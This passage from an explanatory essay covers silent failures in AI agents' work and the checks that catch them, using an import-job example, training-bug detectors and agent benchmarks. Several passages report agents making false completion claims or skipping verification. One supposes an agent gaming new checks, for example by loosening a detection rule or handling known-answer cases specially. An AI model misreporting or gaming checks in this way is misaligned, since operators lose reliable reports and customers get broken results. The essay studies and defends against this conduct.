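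In an April 2026 talk, transcribed in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy gives examples that fit the hypothesis. He describes code from agents that works but is bloated, brittle and full of copied passages. He suspects that the training includes no reward for well-made code, or not a good enough one. In another case, an agent was building an app called MenuGen, where people log in with a Google account and pay through the payment service Stripe. The agent matched payments to accounts by email address. This works for anyone who uses one address for both, but other customers may not receive what they paid for.

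This code would have passed a test with a single address, so it is a good example of code that runs but isn't finished. The example doesn't show where the mistake came from, since a hurried programmer could make it too, and the model may have learned it from code that people wrote.

The forecasting studies give more direct evidence that training can change when an agent stops searching. Ye and colleagues also tested OpenForecaster, a training method that supplies the articles in advance. When a model trained this way had to find its own evidence, it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. Its Brier score was worse than the untrained model's on one set of questions and better on another, so less searching doesn't always mean worse forecasts. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model that had to search during training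 as well. Its searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt, while its calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, improved by 30% to 40%.

Training can also make a model overconfident without making it less accurate. The usual form of GRPO takes each reward's difference from the group average and divides it by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%, and rewards are twice as spread out when it doesn't happen. Dividing by the spread halves the weight of those cases, so training pushes the model's estimate toward 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.15), or about 82%. Ye and colleagues trained models with and without this division. The division made the probabilities too extreme but did not significantly change how often the top answer was right, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

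Researchers could test the hypothesis about code by training three copies of one model on the same programming tasks. The first copy would be rewarded whenever its program ran without an error, and the second only when its program passed hidden tests. The third would face the same hidden tests but would also be scored on its estimate of how likely its work was to be right. The researchers would then give all three copies and the original model jobs with silent failures, such as a simulated import job in which replies to throttled requests look successful.

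The researchers would count false completion claims and the checks each agent made after its code first ran. If the hypothesis is right, the copy rewarded for code that runs should check less and claim success more often than the original. If all the copies behave like the original, the habit probably comes from earlier training or from the lack of information in the task.

### What else could explain the gap

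Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong, but length can't fully explain the gap. Claude worked on gotree for 14 hours and the result was nearly perfect, while the import job may need only a one-line fix.

Missing context is a more plausible explanation. An agent that doesn't know the service's traffic limit can't plan around it, however well it writes code. Karpathy similarly found that writing the code for MenuGen was easy compared with connecting the hosting, payments, web address, passwords and settings. Missing context is hard to separate from poor feedback, since a good error message would supply the missing fact. One test would be to tell the agent the limit at the start but keep the slow morning report. If the agent then does well, it didn't need faster feedback.

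Karpathy puts more weight on what companies choose to train. He attributes models' uneven abilities to a combination of whether a task is "verifiable" and whether "labs care" about it. For example, GPT-4 was much better at chess than GPT-3.5, which he attributes largely to a large amount of chess data that someone at OpenAI decided to add. Chess was just as easy to check before, so if he is right, much of the improvement came from the developers' attention and the extra data.

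Karpathy published the transcript with a language model's summary, which expresses the idea as a rough formula. A model's strength in an area is approximately verifiability times training attention times data coverage times economic value. As it stands, the formula can't be used for calculations, but because it multiplies the factors, one low factor can outweigh high verifiability. If developers ignore a task or have hardly any data for it, the model may stay bad at it even though a computer could check every answer.

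In another of Karpathy's examples, he repeatedly asked models to simplify a small program that trains a language model, and they couldn't, even though a computer could easily check whether a shorter program still gave the same results. A lack of practice seems to explain this failure better than verifier's law does.

Companies probably also choose training tasks partly because they are easy to check. Models would then be best at checkable tasks even if feedback during the task made no difference, so comparing decompilation with live systems can't separate the effect of training from the effect of feedback. Experiments on a single model can. In the robot tasks, telling Opus 5.5 the hidden cause of its failure more than doubled its success rate with no further training. Training and other improvements to the models matter too, since scores on ProgramBench rose while the feedback stayed the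 same.

People also struggle to diagnose problems from weak evidence, as the beer game shows. The investigator who outdid the agent in the real break-in had first watched the agent fail. A fairer comparison would give experienced engineers the import job's morning report and the same access, time and number of changes as the agent. If they couldn't find the traffic limit either, more training might still help the agent, but the company would do better to fix the report first.

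## How to turn a silent failure into an early, specific error

The agent in charge of the import job learns each morning that 92% of the imports were correct, and it can't do much with that figure. The job handles 72,000 replies a night and throws away most of the information in them. If the company keeps that information and acts on it during the night, the same model has a much easier problem.

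### Repairing the import job

With forty requests running at once, or about twenty a second, the job finishes in an hour, but about 3% of the replies come back empty because of throttling. Fixing this takes seven steps.

| Step | What improves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Classify each reply by its content | Exactness, localisation | Someone has to define a good reply |
| Add requests with known answers | Exactness, speed | 1% more traffic, and answers that go out of date |
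| Stop on unexpected empty replies | Speed, damage from a failed attempt | An occasional needless stop |
| Save failed cases and replay them | Speed, noise | Storage, and protection for customers' data |
| Compare one change with the old setting | Noise, localisation | Time, and a few more throttled requests |
| Undo changes that don't help | Damage from a failed attempt | Sometimes a small real benefit |
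| Keep to the permitted rate | Damage from a failed attempt | Two hours a night instead of one |

An empty reply is not reliable by itself, so the job looks up the customer's last confirmed import. If that import found records, the job marks the reply as unconfirmed instead of correct. The agent can write this rule without knowing about the traffic limit. The morning report can then list malformed dates (5%) and unconfirmed empty replies (3%) separately, so an agent that opens a few cases from the second list will no longer find old problems.

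*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested a similar check on tool results. The check verifies that each result has a form the tool can return. It raised no alarms in 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the runs in which Dubey had corrupted the data, nearly always within one step. It can't detect a wrong value that has the right form.

For the second step, one request in every hundred is for a customer whose records the company has already checked. The company picks customers with well-formed dates, so these imports should always succeed, and a single failure is worth investigating. If throttling makes 3% of replies come back empty, the first of these imports will fail after about 3,300 requests in total on average, which takes less than three minutes.

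The job can stop even sooner by counting unconfirmed empty replies. Suppose one customer in a thousand really loses all their records between two nights. The job checks replies in batches of 100, using only customers who had records last time, and stops if four or more in a batch are empty. In a healthy job, a batch reaches four by chance about once a year. With 3% of replies throttled, about 38% of batches do, so the job stops after about 270 requests, or 13 seconds. It keeps a list of the unconfirmed customers so it can import them later.

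For each failed case, the job saves the request, the whole reply, the time and the number of other requests in progress. The agent can then run the saved replies through the job's code, which takes a fraction of a second and gives the same result every time. For this part of the work, this check is almost as good as the one in decompilation. To reproduce a failure on the real service, the agent would also have to recreate the traffic, so the job records the number of requests in progress.

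Silent hardware faults cause a similar problem, because some graphics chips miscalculate only on particular data. *SDCs in the Wild*, a 2026 paper on such faults at the technology company ByteDance, describes a tool that replays the exact workload and data that triggered a failure, instead of running general hardware tests. The paper reports that the tool has dealt with 40 incidents.

### One change at a time

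In the saved cases, the empty replies came when forty requests were in progress, so the agent suspects the higher speed. The usual test would split the customers randomly into two groups and change the speed for only one, so that a bad night would affect both equally. But the groups would share one traffic limit, so the fast group would get the slow group throttled too.

The agent can instead alternate between short periods at four requests and at forty, in random order, on the same night. It needs about 200 requests at each speed. If the higher speed causes throttling, it should see about six unconfirmed empty replies at forty and probably none at four. Detecting the same fault from the overall success rate took about 1,050 requests for each version. (The periods have to be longer if the service counts requests by the minute or the hour.)

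If a change makes no clear difference, the agent restores the old setting before trying anything else. Otherwise useless changes accumulate, and each one makes the next result harder to interpret.

In a different setting, Dubey measured how much going back helps. In 55 runs where an agent had answered wrongly, the harness returned it to the last step where it had gathered facts and let it continue. Trying again produced a right answer 16% of the time, and telling the agent which check had failed raised that to 45%. Adding the details of the finding, which often included the correct total, did not help further, and the rate was 36%. Over all 120 tasks, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73% without breaking any correct run. The study used small models on simple tasks. It tested five kinds of help, and only naming the failed check clearly beat a plain retry after correcting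 for multiple comparisons.

Once the agent knows that speed is the cause, it looks up the permitted rate. If the service allows ten requests a second, the job takes two hours instead of the original ten hours. If the limit isn't documented, the job can raise its rate a little at a time and halve it whenever unconfirmed empty replies appear. It then imports the customers on its list again. The success rate returns to 95%, and the remaining failures are malformed dates, which the agent can work on separately.

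### An alarm on the success rate

Suppose the company can't classify the replies and learns only whether each import succeeded. It can still find out about the fall before morning with a cumulative-sum chart, which adds up small pieces of evidence until there is enough to justify an alarm. The chart keeps a score S:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t))

To detect a fall in the success rate from 95% to 92%, x is ln(0.08/0.05), or about +0.47, after a failure and ln(0.92/0.95), or about −0.032, after a success, so about 15 successes cancel one failure. At 95% there are 19 successes for every failure, which is enough to keep returning the score to zero. At 92% there are only 11.5, so the score climbs until it reaches the alarm threshold.

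| Alarm threshold | False alarms while the rate is 95% | Average requests before an alarm at 92% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | About three a night | About 500 |
| 10 | About one in 50 nights | About 1,100 |

Doubling the threshold roughly doubles the delay but removes nearly all the false alarms. At twenty requests a second, 1,100 requests take less than a minute.

*Many Steps into One* (2026) traces the cumulative-sum chart to a 1954 paper by Page, and this version for successes and failures to Reynolds and Stoumbos in 1999. The cumulative-sum chart's advantage over a simpler chart that tests each reading separately is largest for small, lasting changes. According to a table from the statistics software company JMP, the standard version detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 10 samples, compared with 44 for the simpler chart, and gives fewer false alarms.

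The chart has two weaknesses in the import job. It is tuned to detect a fall to 92%, and with a threshold of 10 it would take about 22,000 requests to detect a fall to 94%. It is also set up as if a healthy job always succeeded 95% of the time. If the nightly rate varies by 1.5 points for ordinary reasons, about one night in six will be at 93.5% or less, and the chart will almost certainly raise an alarm on those nights. A higher threshold wouldn't help much, because the rate really is lower. The rule about unexpected empty replies is faster and more reliable, because very few of those replies have a harmless cause.

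Dubey found a similar difference when monitoring agents. One monitor kept cumulative sums of how unusual each step looked, based on signals such as the agent's output and tool calls. It caught 54% of failed runs but also raised an alarm in 11 of 63 good runs. Two simple checks, which recalculated the agent's totals and confirmed that it had made every required tool call, caught 96% of failed runs with no false alarms. Dubey wrote those checks after looking at the failures, so 120 later runs are a fairer test. In those, the checks caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms. The monitor also had to be recalibrated for each model. When Dubey moved it to another model without recalibrating it, it raised an alarm in 75% of good runs.

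A less precise alarm can still be useful if someone has time to check what it flags. Advani's word-count detector flagged the 10% of runs it rated most suspicious. Half of these flags were false alarms, but the flagged runs included 72% of all false completion claims. With the same number of flags, the best language-model judge found 13% of those claims.

### Silent errors in model training

Engineers who train language models watch the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training data. A falling loss is supposed to show that training is working. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in the training of BLOOM-176B, a language model trained on 384 graphics processors. Each processor held a copy of certain layers. The copies should have stayed identical, but the bug updated them differently, so they slowly drifted apart. The loss looked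 normal, and nobody noticed the problem for ten days.

TrainCheck, Jiang and colleagues' tool, looks for rules that hold in training programs known to work, such as "these copies stay identical", and checks a new program against them while it runs. The researchers reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck caught 18 of them within one training step of the fault. Detectors that watched loss and similar measures together caught two. TrainCheck's reports identified the exact cause in ten cases and came close in the other eight. With rules from five or six working programs, its false-positive rate stayed below 2%.

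Rules learned from examples can miss a fault that breaks none of them. Later tools instead compare a program with a reference, much as in decompilation. *TTrace* (2025) compares intermediate values and allows for small differences caused by rounding. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes most sources of random variation, so that two correct runs should match bit for bit, and reports the first operation whose result differs.

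Finding the first point where a run differs from a reference run is valuable because the symptoms appear so late. In one run on over a thousand processors at ByteDance, an alert came after more than 3,000 steps, and experts spent five days changing settings without finding the cause. A rare fault in one small operation had corrupted a few values, which at first changed the loss by only about 0.00001. Zhou and colleagues report that OpGuard has diagnosed 20 production bugs and cut diagnosis time from days to minutes. However, it needs a comparable run as a reference, and rerunning a large training job takes a lot of compute.

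Some checks don't need a long run. *torchtest2* (2026) applies handwritten rules to a single batch of data before training starts, and needs no reference.

Coding agents now run such checks themselves. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system at Amazon that tests each part of a training job separately against a trusted reference. The system found 61 problems, 32 of them silent, across three training frameworks and five models. The checks on individual parts were the first to find 29 of the silent problems. At least 16 of the silent problems were in jobs that had passed the checks on the whole run.

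In one case, the software that loaded a model swapped the rows and columns of some of the model's matrices. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it still fell, and the check on the whole run tested only whether training was stable. The 61 problems are only those Plumbline found, so the count doesn't show how many it missed. Plumbline also can't check a component that has no trusted reference yet.

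The agent in Plumbline chooses which checks to run, but it can't change how the system judges the results. A check that can't finish counts as inconclusive, never as a pass. Every diagnosis ends by proposing the check that takes the least work and would catch the same problem next time. A person has to approve that check. The import job could likewise add a check after each new kind of failure.

### Checks that an agent can't skip

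An agent that can decide when to run a check may declare the task finished without running it. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes how the company prevents this when agents change thousands of software components without direct supervision. The agent has a single tool for checking its work, and the software behind that tool chooses the right formatting, build and test programs for each component. The harness also runs all these checks before the agent can submit a change, and blocks the change if any fail.

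The checks extract the relevant error messages from output that may run to pages, and return only a very short message when everything passes. This makes errors easier to locate and leaves the agent more room for the task.

In Spotify's view, the most serious failure is a change that passes every automatic test but does the wrong thing, which can happen when a component has few tests. Spotify therefore has a language model compare each change with the original request. The model rejects about a quarter of sessions, most often because the agent did more than asked, and the agent then corrects itself about half the time. Spotify had not yet evaluated the model's judgments, so some of the rejected changes may have been fine. It also says that without these checks, agents often produce code that doesn't work, but it gives no figures for the difference.

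### How good are the tests that agents write?

A company could ask the agent to write the checks as well. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents do this for 165 of the programs in ProgramBench. Each agent received a detailed description of what a program should do and had to write a complete set of tests for it. The researchers then ran those tests on an average of 74 faulty versions of each program, deliberately breaking one requirement in each version.

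The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 55.5% of the faults. GPT-6 Astra caught 50.1%, and the other four models each caught less than 40%. The tests were rarely wrong, since 96% of the ones Opus wrote passed on the correct program, but they didn't check enough. Programs that Opus wrote from the same descriptions passed 92% of the reference tests, so it evidently understood most of the requirements.

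In one faulty version, a search command accepted several files but searched only the first. GPT-5.6 Sol tested it with one file and missed the fault, while Opus tested it with two and caught it. In another faulty version, a program produced a script for the wrong command shell. Opus requested the script but checked only that it was long and mentioned some commands, so the wrong script passed.

When Sol could run the correct program to look up the right answer for any input, the share of faults it caught rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. As in ProgramBench, the difficulty was choosing what to test. Sol's score rose more with extra effort, from 31.3% at the lowest setting to 46.5% at a much higher one. The combined tests from Opus, Sol and Gemini still missed 41% of the faults.

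These percentages probably understate how many ordinary bugs the tests would catch, because the researchers made each fault as narrow as possible, and 73% of the faults cause only one reference test to fail. But the agents also had unusually good descriptions of the programs. When Sol had only the developers' own documentation for 30 of the programs, it caught 4.0% of the faults, compared with 25.5% when it had the detailed descriptions.

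Passing tests like these is therefore weak evidence. If a program has a 10% chance of containing such a fault, and the tests catch 55% of such faults, a pass lowers that chance only to about 5%.

The same method can show whether the agent's tests are any good before anyone relies on them. For the import job, the company can make the stand-in service return empty replies, marked as successful, whenever traffic exceeds ten requests a second. If all the agent's tests still pass, they can't detect this failure. Some of Wen and colleagues' checks pass only if they also catch a fault that the system has planted. Agents rarely do this on their own. Opus tried to create faulty versions for 33 of the 165 programs, and Sol never did.

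### Working rules when there is no better check

Sometimes nobody can supply a better check, and the agent has to gather its own evidence. Xie and colleagues wrote their LEAF-Lite rules for this situation, after finding that robot agents mostly failed because they didn't identify the hidden cause. Under these rules, before the agent does anything it can't easily undo, it tests the assumption behind that action in a small, reversible way. After completing each step, it rechecks all the earlier ones. After a failed attempt, it writes down what it did and saw, then changes at least one important choice, such as which object to move first. Changing only the speed, the force or a small distance doesn't count. The agent also must not explain away unexpected results.

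The researchers added these rules to the instructions for GPT-6.1 Sol and compared the results with those of other harnesses, using the same model, tools and 120 versions of the tasks:

| Harness | First attempt | Within three attempts | Tokens per run | Undone steps restored | False completion claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added rules | 47.5% | 75.0% | 5.0 million | 25% | 22% |
| RPent | 48.3% | 84.2% | 3.6 million | 33% | 28% |
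| LEAF-Lite | 52.5% | 90.0% | 3.5 million | 60% | 14% |

LEAF-Lite solved 18 more versions than the agent with no added rules and used about 30% fewer tokens. Most of the gain came after the first attempt, when the agent at least knew it had failed. RPent also makes the agent change a named choice after a failure, and starts each new attempt in a fresh session with a written summary of the last one.

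The lead over RPent is less certain. LEAF-Lite solved eight versions that RPent didn't, and RPent solved one that LEAF-Lite didn't. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time, and this calculation treats three versions of one task as if they were unrelated. Xie and colleagues also wrote the rules after studying failures on these same tasks. One of the rules' examples, lowering the closed gripper slowly, is the test that reveals the transparent lid in Clear Cover. New tasks would better show how much the rules help in general.

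For the import job, the agent might run a small, reversible test by sending six requests at a time for two minutes before trying forty. After raising the speed, it would check the known answers again. If the failures continued, it would have to change something other than how long it waits before retrying.

### Failures that stay late or hidden

Even with better checks, catching faults takes many requests. A fault that affects one reply in 100,000 has about an even chance of occurring on a given night, and the 720 requests with known answers would take about 140 nights to catch it. At a company with 200 customers, even common faults take longer to detect. The cumulative-sum chart, which needs 1,100 requests to detect a fall to 92%, would take almost six nights.

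Each new check also gives the agent something else to game. If the company asks the agent to reduce the number of unconfirmed empty replies, it can loosen the rule that marks them. It could also handle the customers with known answers carefully while rushing the rest. The company can make both harder by changing those customers often, hiding which ones they are, and keeping the rules where the agent can't edit them.

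Even the improved stand-in may leave out a limit, such as an undocumented daily quota. The agent could then pass every simulated test and still run out of requests overnight.

Some wrong results look exactly like right ones. If the service returns a customer's old address, the reply has the right form and nothing in it signals an error. Dubey concludes that only an outside reference can expose such values. The company might find out weeks later, when a parcel comes back. It could phone 50 customers a month to check their addresses, but if 1% of the addresses were wrong, those calls would miss the problem about 60% of the time.

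Other outcomes can't be checked early. If the company sped up its imports to reduce cancellations at the end of the year, it has to wait until then to find out whether that worked. It could count complaints in the meantime, but some customers leave without complaining.
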